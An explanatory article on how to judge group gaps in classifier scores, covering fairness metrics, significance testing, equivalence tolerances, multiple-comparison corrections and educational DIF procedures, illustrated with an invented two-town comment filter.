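# Do statistically significant score differences between groups always mean a classifier is harmfully biased?

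## What does it mean for a classifier to score groups differently?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually two, such as toxic or acceptable comments, suspicious or ordinary benefit claims, and faces on or off a watchlist. Most machine-learned classifiers output a score rather than a yes or no. The score is higher when a case is more likely to belong to the class the operator wants to find. The operator then picks a threshold, and the system acts on cases that score above it, for example by removing the comment or referring the claim to an investigator.

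Since these systems act on people, auditors compare their results for different groups, such as men and women or older and younger claimants. They often find a difference, and it is often statistically significant, meaning larger than sampling chance would usually produce if the true gap were zero. Whether such a difference justifies calling the classifier biased, or harmful, depends on what differs between the groups and on what "bias" means.

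### An invented comment filter

Suppose a local newspaper runs a toxicity filter on its comment pages, and its readers live in two towns, Ashby and Barton. The filter gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, and the newspaper removes everything above 0.5. Moderators have read twenty of the comments and decided for themselves which are toxic, and their verdict is the true label. Twenty comments are too few to draw conclusions from, so we'll treat each one as a thousand like it, which lets us ignore chance.

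| True label | Scores of Ashby comments | Scores of Barton comments |
|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Toxic | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

Most of the standard vocabulary comes down to counting entries in this table.

| Measure | What it counts | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all comments that are toxic | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
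| False positive rate | Share of non-toxic comments removed | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| False negative rate | Share of toxic comments left up | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Precision | Share of removed comments that are toxic | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| AUC | Chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random non-toxic one | 14 of 16 pairs (0.875) | 21 of 24 pairs (0.875) |

People mix up the false positive rate and precision all the time. To get the false positive rate, take the harmless comments and count how many the newspaper removed. To get precision, take the removed comments and count how many were toxic. The two can come apart, as they do here: a harmless comment runs the same 25% risk of removal in either town, yet two out of three comments removed from Ashby were harmless, against one in four from Barton. (The different base rates are responsible.)

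The word "positive" can also mislead, because it means only that a case belongs to the class the operator wants to find, which may be bad news for the person concerned. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, notes that the consequences of false positives and false negatives switch between uses. In hiring, a false negative denies a good applicant a job, whereas in predicting loan defaults, a false positive denies a reliable borrower a loan.

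AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. Random guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and 1.0 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one. The newspaper's filter falls short of 1.0 because it gives some toxic comments 0.4 and some harmless ones 0.6. No threshold can classify both comments in such a mis-ordered pair correctly.

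A calibrated filter's scores can be read as probabilities. In every group, about 70% of the comments that score 0.7 are toxic, about 20% of those that score 0.2 are, and so on. The newspaper's filter is far from calibrated, since every comment at 0.4 is toxic and no comment at 0.6 is. *Classification* stresses that even a calibrated score describes the whole set of comments that share it, not any single comment. The definition includes "in every group" because a filter can be calibrated over all readers together but not within one town.

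Real base rates do differ this much. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit had crowd workers label about 1.8 million online comments for toxicity. The workers judged 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. The dataset groups comments by the identity they mention, whoever wrote them, so a gap between groups concerns how a filter handles a topic and only indirectly how it handles a set of authors. Borkan and colleagues also warn that their method assumes reliable labels, which aren't available in every use. If the newspaper's moderators were harsher on Barton, every figure in the tables above would reflect that.

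### What can vary

When someone reports that a classifier "varies across groups", they may have compared the groups' average scores, the scores of examples that share a true label, or the error rates at the threshold in use. Small changes to the newspaper's filter show that the gap between groups on one of these measures can change without a matching change in the others.

| Version of the filter | Average score, all comments (Ashby / Barton) | Average score, non-toxic only | Average score, toxic only | False positive rate | False negative rate |
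|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 25% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| Every Ashby score up by 0.05 | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 25% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| Every Ashby score up by 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 25% / 25% | 0% / 50% |
| All non-toxic Barton comments at 0.3 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 25% / 0% | 50% / 50% |

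The original filter scores Barton's comments a good deal higher on average than Ashby's. But harmless comments get the same spread of scores whether they come from Barton or Ashby, and so do toxic comments. The whole gap exists because a larger share of Barton's comments are toxic.

Adding 0.05 to every Ashby score produces a score shift, meaning that one group's scores are consistently higher than those for comparable comments from the other. No comment crosses 0.5, so the newspaper removes the same comments as before and the error rates stay equal. If an editor lowered the threshold to 0.42, the error rates would no longer be equal, because the newspaper would catch both of Ashby's toxic comments and still miss half of Barton's.

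The version with 0.12 added is the most likely to mislead an auditor. The two towns now have identical average scores, so an auditor who compared only those would find no difference. Yet the newspaper removes all of Ashby's toxic comments and only half of Barton's. The averages match because the difference in base rates cancels out the difference in how the classifier scores comparable comments.

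In the last version, every average score matches the original filter's, even within each true label. Yet the newspaper no longer removes harmless comments from Barton, while it still removes a quarter of Ashby's. The averages don't show this difference because error rates depend on how many scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

If scores within each true label have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' error rates match at any shared threshold. *Classification* calls this condition separation and writes it as R ⊥ A | Y, meaning that the score R is statistically independent of group membership A given the true label Y. A different condition, independence (R ⊥ A), requires the distribution of scores over all comments, regardless of label, to be the same in both groups. Independence guarantees equal removal rates at a shared threshold, but not equal error rates.

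Researchers have built fairness metrics on all of these comparisons. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, drew on 146 papers about social bias in language processing and fitted 22 metrics into a single scheme. One metric compares the scores of all examples in a group with those of the whole test set. Two others, from Borkan and colleagues, compare scores within a single class, one using only toxic examples and the other only non-toxic ones. Of the 16 metrics that compare groups, 13 use the classifier's final predictions, typically through error rates or accuracy. Two auditors using different metrics can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the same classifier "varies across groups".

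### What "bias" can mean

The word "bias" causes more trouble than "variation" does, because one of its meanings carries an accusation and the others don't.

To a statistician, an estimate is biased if it tends to miss in the same direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts this with random error, which balances out on average. If the newspaper estimated how toxic its pages are by reading only the comments that users had reported, its estimate would be too high every week, and reading more reported comments would not help. The estimate would be biased, but it would not wrong anyone. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) tentatively traces this usage to the statistician Ronald Fisher and notes that the word in its strictest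 sense carries no sentiment.

In machine learning, people also use "bias" for any measured gap between groups. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", and counts a prediction as treatment. By that definition every working classifier is biased, because it gives different labels to different kinds of things, as a filter does with comments. The definition also covers astronomers' software for sorting galaxies, which can't be harmed by how they are labeled.

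Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) use both senses of "biased" in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They call it an overloaded term for models that perform differently across groups, then show that many common summaries of such differences are themselves biased in the statistician's sense. Even if a model performs identically on every group, its measured performance on small samples will differ slightly between groups, and a summary that adds up the sizes of those differences can only overestimate the true difference, which is zero.

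Bias can also mean unfair harm. *Bias by Design?* (2025), which collects definitions used in AI and healthcare, includes one under which an algorithm is biased when it benefits or disadvantages some people more than others "without a justified reason for such unequal impacts". ISO/IEC prefer to call this unfairness, and give two examples to distinguish it from bias. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them, but can still be fair if its idea of a relevant qualification does not discriminate against particular demographics. A university that rejects every applicant shows no bias, but the qualified applicants have good reason to feel unfairly treated.

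A group gap is any difference between groups in scores, error rates or outcomes, whether or not it is wrong. Harmful bias is a group gap, or a hidden fault, that wrongs or disadvantages people in a particular use of the classifier. Some authors call it "problematic bias".

Using the single word "bias" for both a gap between groups and a wrong can make a faulty argument look sound. Suppose Barton's comments get higher scores than Ashby's, by more than chance could explain. Someone might argue that a systematic difference between groups is bias, and bias is unfair, so the filter is unfair to Barton. "Bias" means a gap in the first premise and a wrong in the second, and nothing in the argument establishes that this gap is a wrong. People can make the same mistake in reverse, going from "we found no gap" to "the filter is fair", and the version with matching averages shows how wrong that conclusion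 can be.

The argument lacks a standard for judging bias. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) observes that any judgement of bias presupposes one, and lists some candidates: equal treatment, demographic proportionality, individual desert, historical repair, need and expected welfare. A filter could satisfy some of them and fail others. Neuman also cites a 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues, which found that researchers in many language-processing studies identified differences between groups without clearly saying what harm they had in mind. It is unsurprising, then, that *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) describes the debate between AI researchers and their critics as cycles of "misunderstanding, equivocation, and talking past one another".

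### Where people stand

The strictest position counts any variation in performance between groups as bias. Borkan and colleagues use this as their working definition, and consider unintended bias to be present if a model's performance, on the relevant metrics, "varies across the set of designated groups". Performance here is measured against true labels, so Barton's higher average in the original filter would not count as bias under this definition. The definition also sets no minimum size for the variation and does not mention consequences. But Borkan and colleagues also write that not all differences in score distributions imply harmful bias, and that developers should decide subtle cases one by one.

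Others treat a gap as evidence that needs explaining. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, object to the common practice of treating a difference in performance between subgroups as proof of a fairness violation. The difference may reflect real differences between the populations or result from how the data was selected, and auditors cannot tell which from the performance figures alone. They want auditors to state their assumptions about how the data arose and to control for relevant differences between the groups before interpreting what is left. *Classification* similarly argues that fairness criteria in general can "help surface issues", but that developers should not optimise for them without further thought.

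The remaining position is that a gap counts only if it harms someone in actual use. ISO/IEC come closest to it. They call any systematic difference bias, but they say its effect can be negative, neutral or positive, and that what counts as negative can depend on the use. Sorting people by age may be unacceptable in hiring but essential in medicine. If a self-driving car's vision system keeps mistaking mailboxes for fire hydrants, the error is systematic but harmless, as long as the car avoids both equally. This position can overlap with the demand for an explanation. Pfohl and colleagues themselves hold that fairness depends on what happens to people when someone acts on a model's output, and is not a property of the model.

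The filter that adds 0.05 to every Ashby score shows how the three differ. Under the working definition of Borkan and colleagues, the filter has unintended bias if the auditor's metrics compare scores within each true label. An auditor who wants an explanation would find out why harmless comments from Ashby score higher. Perhaps people there swear more when they are being friendly. An auditor who cares only about harm would ask the newspaper what it does with the scores. If it only removes comments above 0.5, no reader in Ashby has lost anything. If it also puts the lowest-scoring comments at the top of the page, comments from Ashby's readers appear slightly lower in every thread.

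## What does a significance test on a group gap show?

In the tables for Ashby and Barton, each comment stood for a thousand, so chance could be ignored. An auditor of a real filter has only a sample. Even if the filter treats harmless comments from both towns alike, their false positive rates in the sample will rarely be identical, just as two people who each toss a coin 100 times rarely get the same number of heads. Auditors use a significance test to judge whether a gap is too large to attribute to chance.

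### The test for two rates

Suppose the newspaper buys a better filter, and its moderators collect 1,000 harmless comments from each town to test it. The filter removes 50 from Ashby and 55 from Barton, so the false positive rates are 5.0% and 5.5%. The auditor assumes for the sake of argument that the true rates are equal (statisticians call this the null hypothesis) and works out how likely a gap at least this large would then be.

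1. Pool the two groups to estimate the rate they would share. The filter removed 105 of 2,000 harmless comments, so the pooled rate r is 5.25%.
2. Calculate the standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to the next if both groups had that rate. It equals √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harmless comments, and here it comes to about 1 percentage point.
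3. Divide the gap by the standard error. The result is called z, and here it is about 0.5.
4. Use the normal curve to turn z into a p-value, the share of samples that would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true rates were equal. For a z of 0.5 the p-value is about 0.62.

In one line, with r₁ and r₂ for the two observed rates:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

By convention, a result is significant "at the 5% level" if its p-value is below 0.05, which means a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. A gap of 0.5 points with 1,000 comments per town is far from significant.

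Suppose the moderators now label 100,000 harmless comments from each town, and the rates stay at 5.0% and 5.5%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is now a tenth of what it was. That makes z about 5.0 and the p-value roughly one in two million. The p-value fell only because the newspaper labelled more comments. The filter is the same, and Barton's readers are no worse off than before.

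A large gap can also fail to reach statistical significance if the sample is small. Suppose the false positive rates are 5% and 10%, measured on only 50 harmless comments per town. (These rates are illustrative, since 5% of 50 is 2.5 comments.) The gap is ten times larger than before, and one town's readers lose harmless comments twice as often as the other's, yet z is only about 0.95 and the p-value about 0.34. With counts this small, a careful auditor would use an exact calculation such as Fisher's exact test instead of the normal curve, but the gap would still not be significant.

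In a test on false positive rates, only the harmless comments count toward the sample size n. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation pipeline, restricts its tests to these comments because using a subgroup's full size would overstate the evidence.

### What the p-value leaves out

A p-value of 0.03 means that if the groups were really equal, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 3% of the time. People often misread it as a 3% chance that the groups are equal. Wang (2026) explains in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* that a p-value can't give that probability because its calculation assumes the groups are equal.

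The p-value also doesn't measure how big the gap is, because z depends on both the gap and the sample size. A z of 5 can come from a 0.5-point gap with 100,000 comments per town, or from a 5-point gap with about 1,400 per town.

A significance test also doesn't identify the cause of a gap. The formula uses only two rates and two sample sizes, so friendly swearing, uneven moderation or a skewed sample could each produce the same z. If the labels or the sampling created the gap, collecting more data of the same kind only makes the auditor more certain that the gap exists.

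The calculation also doesn't measure harm. If a spam filter and a benefits fraud model wrongly flag the same numbers of people, they get the same z, even though people flagged by the filter have to look in a junk folder and people flagged by the fraud model may go weeks without money.

### Intervals, power and tolerances

A confidence interval at least brings back the size of the gap. The usual 95% interval is

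(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

If the auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap. With 1,000 comments per town, the interval for Barton's excess runs from about −1.5 to +2.5 points. With 100,000, it runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so the gap is almost certainly real but small. With 50, it runs from −5 to +15. An auditor who reported "no significant difference" from that smallest sample would be correct but would omit that Barton's readers may be losing harmless comments at a rate 15 points higher than Ashby's.

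Wang describes a similar case in which a system selects 12 of 40 people from one group and 80 of 200 from another. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −26 to +6 points. Wang recommends collecting more evidence, avoiding confident claims in either direction, and considering acting anyway if the potential harm is serious.

An auditor checking whether two groups differ should compute an interval for the gap between their rates. Auditors often draw a separate interval around each group's rate instead and conclude that the groups don't differ if the two overlap, but such intervals can overlap even when the gap is statistically significant. With 20,000 harmless comments per town, the interval for Ashby would be 4.7% to 5.3% and the one for Barton 5.2% to 5.8%. These overlap, but the interval for the gap is 0.06 to 0.94 percentage points, which excludes zero.

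Statistical power is the probability that a test will be significant when a true gap of a given size exists. If the true rates are 5% and 10%, an audit with 50 harmless comments per town has a power of only about 16%. To reach the usual 80%, the newspaper would need about 435 comments per town. To detect a gap between 5.0% and 5.5% with the same power, it would need about 31,000. Readers can conclude very little from a non-significant result unless they also know the test's power.

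Even with high power, though, an ordinary significance test puts the question in an awkward way. Hardly anyone needs to know whether two rates are exactly equal. What people want to know is whether the gap is small enough to live with, and equivalence testing addresses that directly. The method comes from drug regulation, where Schuirmann introduced it in 1987 for showing that two versions of a drug behave alike. The auditor first states a tolerance, δ. The null hypothesis is then that the gap is at least as large as δ, and the classifier passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the auditor checks whether the 90% interval for the gap lies wholly between −δ and +δ. (It is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

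Huang and Hooker (2026) base an audit protocol on this in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The verdict is "pass" if the interval lies inside the tolerance, "fail" if it lies entirely outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise. The table applies their rule to the newspaper's filter with an invented tolerance of 1 point.

| False positive rates | Harmless comments per town | z | Significant? | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Verdict at a 1-point tolerance |
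|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% / 5.5% | 1,000 | 0.5 | No | −1.1 to 2.1 | Insufficient information |
| 5.0% / 5.5% | 100,000 | 5.0 | Yes | 0.3 to 0.7 | Pass |
| 5% / 10% | 50 | 0.95 | No | −3.6 to 13.6 | Insufficient information |
| 5% / 10% | 5,000 | 9.5 | Yes | 4.1 to 5.9 | Fail |

The only comparison that passes has a highly significant gap, and the two with non-significant gaps do not pass. The incentives also differ, because a company that has to avoid a significant result does best to test as few people as possible, while one that has to demonstrate equivalence needs a large sample.

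The methods differ on who bears the burden of proof. Huang and Hooker place it on the firm. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, place it on the accuser when the purpose is to certify a violation. The auditor then declares a violation only if the lower confidence bound for the gap exceeds the tolerance. For early warnings, where missing a real problem is worse than raising an extra alarm, they offer more sensitive tests that produce more false alarms near the tolerance. With either kind of test, a gap can be clearly above zero and still not count as a violation.

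In the United States, health insurers often require "prior authorization", a check that a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay. The company Anterior, for example, sells software that recommends approving a request or passing it to a human reviewer. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 cases, using a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap in error rates between groups. The error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the 95% interval for the gap, −1.7 to +0.7 points, was well within the tolerance. For race, they had only 920 usable cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval, −4.8 to +3.7 points, was barely within the tolerance. But the power to detect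 a 5-point gap was only 0.51, and the interval extended beyond the tolerance once they adjusted for differences in the medical guidelines that applied. Under their rules, either of these problems makes a result inconclusive, so they classified the result for race as inconclusive.

The tolerance is easier to question. Anterior chose it for its own product, and when the overall error rate is around 6%, a 5-point gap would mean nearly twice as many errors for one group as for the other. No statistical method can supply the right tolerance, though testers and courts have rules they use. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) allows a different limit in each direction, which would suit a use where only one group stands to lose much.

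### Three ways to get false alarms

So far the auditor has run one test on independent examples, but real audits usually involve many tests, and the examples are often far from independent.

Running many tests can produce significant results by chance. An audit of a toxicity filter might cover 50 identity terms and five metrics, which makes 250 tests. If the filter has no true gaps, about 12 of the tests will still come out significant at the 5% level. An auditor who publishes only those 12 will make the filter look biased even though none of the gaps are real.

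The two standard remedies are the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Bonferroni divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 250 p-values has to fall below 0.0002, or a z beyond about 3.7. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Benjamini-Hochberg is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k/250 times the share of false alarms they will accept, say 10%. The smallest p-value then has a limit of 0.0004 and the hundredth a limit of 0.04. The auditor finds the last p-value that meets its limit and reports the gaps for that p-value and all those before it.

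Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces a test's power. The audit with 435 comments per town had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, but after a Bonferroni correction for 250 tests it has about an 18% chance. Wang therefore suggests choosing a few primary comparisons in advance, correcting only for those, and treating all other results as exploratory until someone replicates them.

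Auditors can also run many tests without noticing. If they look through all pairs of groups and test only the pair with the largest gap, they have in effect tested every pair. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* avoids this by testing every pair and correcting for the full number of tests. Software that searches automatically for badly served subgroups has the same problem on a larger scale. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), one such tool, SliceLine, detected real gaps when tuned to do so, but with "severely inflated" rates of false alarms.

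**Shared templates.** Auditors often write a few template sentences and fill each with many names or identity terms. For example, an audit might fill each of ten templates with 100 names common in one group and 100 names common in another. If the classifier wrongly flags one template whenever the name comes from the first group, and flags nothing else, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 sentences for the first group and none in 1,000 for the second. The formula then gives a z of about 10. But all 100 errors come from one template. Counting by template gives one error in ten for the first group and none in ten for the second, with a z of about 1.

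The formula assumes independent examples, and 100 copies of a sentence with different names are close to being one example. Wang recommends computing the metric for each template before averaging, or using a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole templates at random to see how much the result varies. The audit should also report the number of templates, since 2,000 sentences built from ten templates can look like more evidence than they are.

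When auditors compare more than a few groups, they often summarize the gaps in one number, such as the difference between the highest and lowest rate or the variance of the rates. Suppose ten groups of 100 people all have a true error rate of 10%. Chance alone will give the observed rates a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and typically put the highest and lowest about 9 points apart.

Lum and colleagues worked out the size of this distortion for the variance. On average, the variance of the observed rates equals the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance of the individual rates. In the example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 3 points squared, so the auditor sees only sampling variance. A seemingly simple remedy is to estimate the sampling variance from the group sizes and subtract it. The distortion also makes comparisons unfair.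 If an auditor splits the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the classifier will tend to look worse on language only because the language groups are smaller.

A single correction is not enough when the auditor wants a confidence interval from an ordinary bootstrap, which redraws people at random from each group and recalculates the summary each time. Redrawing adds noise to a sample that was already noisy. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both sources of noise and call the result a double-corrected estimator. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance. In 1,000 runs, the 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance, while 99.7% of those with the double correction did.

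They then trained a classifier on the Adult Income dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared its true positive rate (the share of high earners it correctly identified) across five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up only 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which an auditor would read as strong evidence of a disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so this dataset can't show whether the classifier worked equally well for every group. Observed rates are practically never identical, and a variance can't be negative, so an uncorrected interval will exclude zero almost regardless of whether the groups truly differ.

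### Significance as the definition of unfairness

All of this treats significance as evidence about a gap. Some recent proposals go further and use it to define unfairness.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) rightly criticises the way many auditors compare a gap with a fixed limit, such as 10 points, whether the group has ten people or ten thousand. The paper's replacement measures statistical parity, which compares how often a group gets the favourable decision with how often everyone else does. It uses a test much like the one above for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones. The paper defines a classifier as violating statistical parity for a group if the test rejects a gap of zero.

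The new test handles noise well. In data from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, some small groups crossed the 10-point limit in about half of 20 random splits of the data, while the test consistently found no violation. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that a group can be too small for the test to find a violation. If a classifier turns down 90% of all people, for example, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to find one, even if all of them are turned down. They call the range below such limits the "no-power" zone.

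As a definition, however, it has odd results. The newspaper filter's half-point gap would not be a violation if the moderators labeled 1,000 comments per town, but would clearly be one if they labeled 100,000. In the example with 90% rejections, nothing the classifier did to a group of 20 people could count as a violation. In the Adult Income data, the test flagged a large group whose gap was under 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues count this as a success over the fixed limit, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, repeats the claim that rigid limits miss significant disparities in large groups. That gap may have mattered, but its significance doesn't show that it did, because in a large enough group almost any gap is significant. The definition also still relies on an arbitrary limit, which its proponents hope to avoid. It replaces a limit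 on the size of the gap, which people can debate in terms of consequences, with a 5% convention that has nothing to do with consequences.

Ferrara and colleagues' method repeats the original mistake of treating a gap between groups as a wrong. They encourage this mistake by calling the region where their test rejects zero the "discrimination zone". Statistical parity also ignores the true labels, so a significant gap may reflect only different base rates. To their credit, Ferrara and colleagues tell auditors to report every metric they tested and not to treat the intervals as a standalone justification for deploying a system. The method would be easy to repair by comparing the intervals with a stated tolerance instead of with zero.

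*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) reports a t-statistic that is far too high for its data. Joshi trained four models to predict reoffending, split the data into 250 parts, calculated each metric separately for Black and white people in every part, and compared the two sets of results with t-tests. One model's predictions were 0.9 percentage points more accurate for white people, with a t of 15.1 (t reads much like z). The paper cites 250,000 observations, but its tables add up to 25,750 people. For that many people, the ordinary test for two rates gives a z of about 1.5, and even 250,000 people would give only about 4.7. Splitting the same people into 250 parts adds no information, so a sound test on the parts should roughly agree with a test on the people.

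Some of the larger gaps are still significant under an ordinary test. Joshi's random forest model predicted "will not reoffend" 6.4 points less often for Black people, and the ordinary test gives a z of about 11 for this gap, compared with 112 in the paper. But the paper also reports "reverse discrimination" against white people based on a 0.1-point gap in false positive rates, which an ordinary test on these people could not distinguish from zero. Even if that gap were real, it would amount to one person in a thousand. Joshi finds the models biased against Black people by some definitions and against white people by others, and calls for stricter definitions. This conflict comes from the choice of metric, so a lower p-value would not resolve it.

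Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, take the two groups' error rates as known and measure bias by how many people per group an auditor would need to detect the difference. A smaller number means a more biased classifier. Error rates of 5% and 10% require 463 people per group, and their formula gives about 34,000 for 5.0% and 5.5%. This avoids the worst problem with the size-adaptive definition, because a company can't improve its result by testing fewer people. The measure also gives sensible results when errors are rare, whereas the ratio of two tiny error rates can vary widely.

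The new measure can rank classifiers quite differently from simpler measures. Of five face recognition systems tested on white faces, one correctly recognised 77% of women and 86% of men. That system was the most biased of the five by the difference in error rates, the least biased by their ratio, and in the middle by the new measure. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use their measure only to rank classifiers and don't propose a cut-off for unacceptable bias.

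But a gap that is hard to detect can still be serious. A fraud system might wrongly freeze the payments of 1 in 10,000 honest claimants in one group and 3 in 10,000 in another. An auditor would need about 80,000 people per group to detect that difference, more than twice as many as for the newspaper's half-point gap in deleted comments. If bias were measured by how easily a gap can be detected, the comment filter would be the more biased of the two.

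## How large must a gap be for testers and courts to treat it as important?

A gap has practical significance if it is large enough to matter to the people it affects, regardless of how many cases an auditor has counted. Someone has to choose that threshold and defend it. Educational test writers and American employment lawyers were arguing over such thresholds long before anyone audited a comment filter.

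### Test questions that are harder for one group

Suppose 60% of boys and 50% of girls answer a mathematics question correctly. The boys may know more of the mathematics, perhaps because of how their schools taught it, or something about the question may make it harder for girls who know just as much. To find out which, testers compare boys and girls of equal ability. If those who got 30 of the test's 40 questions right do equally well on this one, and the same holds at other total scores, then the 10-point gap reflects a difference across the whole test. Such a gap resembles the higher average score of Barton's comments in the original filter. If girls do much worse than boys with the same total, the question shows differential item functioning, or DIF.

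The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE, checks its questions for DIF routinely. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, describes the procedure, which uses a statistic that Mantel and Haenszel devised for medical research in 1959. In outline, it works like this:

1. Sort the test-takers into sets with the same total score.
2. In each set, calculate each group's odds on the question, meaning the number who got it right divided by the number who got it wrong.
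3. Divide the odds of the "reference group" (usually white or male test-takers) by those of the "focal group" (for example Black or female test-takers). Combine these ratios across all the sets, giving more weight to larger ones, and call the result α.
4. Convert α to ETS's scale of question difficulty with the formula D = −2.35 ln α. A negative D means the question is harder for the focal group than for comparable members of the reference group.

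ETS then puts the question in one of three categories, ignoring the sign of D.

| Category | Cut-off | How ETS uses the question |
|---|---|---|
| A | D is below 1.0, or not significantly different from zero | First choice |
| B | Everything between A and C | If there are too few suitable A questions, with a preference for smaller D |
| C | D is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0 | Only if the test plan requires it and reviewers judge that the cause is not bias |

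Suppose 80% of the reference group with a given total score answer a question correctly. A D of −1.0 means that about 72% of the focal group with the same total score do, and a D of −1.5 means about 68%.

A very large sample cannot put a trivial difference into category C, because the significance test compares D with 1.0 instead of zero. Tang, Xie and Zhu's rule for certifying a violation uses the same logic. A question with a large D still goes into category A if too few people have answered it for the result to be significant. ETS calculates the statistic only when it has enough people in each group, and Zwick's *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (2012) examined both those minimum group sizes and the strictness of the cut-offs.

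Even a category C result doesn't show that a question is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with the same total score do. The question is fair in a licensing test for nurses, because every nurse should know the answer, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge. Questions about the military tend to be harder for women than for comparable men, so ETS avoids them in tests of general skills but still asks about America's wars in tests of American history. DIF is unfair when its cause has nothing to do with what the question is supposed to measure, and only people can judge that.

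ETS therefore requires anyone who puts a category C question in a test to document why, and a second reviewer must agree that the test needed it. If a question is found to be in category C only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test decide whether the question should count. If they think it may be unfair, ETS removes it before calculating anyone's score.

Matching people by total score can also go wrong. If a test has many algebra questions and few on geometry, people with the same total know about the same amount of algebra but may know different amounts of geometry, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. The total score might also be unfair. ETS reduces this risk by removing suspicious questions from the total and repeating the analysis, but that helps only if most of the questions are fair. If every question were harder for one group to the same degree,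 that group's totals would be too low by a similar amount, and comparing people with equal totals would hide the problem. To rule that out, ETS needs separate evidence that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure.

Three American professional bodies jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which cover tests as a whole. The 2014 edition states that group differences in outcomes "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias", but that such differences don't by themselves make the use of a test biased or unfair. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three bodies, quoted this passage when critics asked the University of California to drop admissions tests because of racial gaps in scores. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) attributes the gaps to unequal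 schooling and compares blaming the test to "blaming a thermometer for global warming". The comparison is fair if the test has already been checked for bias, and the *Standards* require that check when groups' outcomes differ.

The 2014 edition is still the current one. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who would revise it, and NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the revision for April 2026. At a related session, AERA and NCME invited members to respond to major changes the committee had proposed.

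### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, an employer's selection test can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others, while disparate treatment means intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it.

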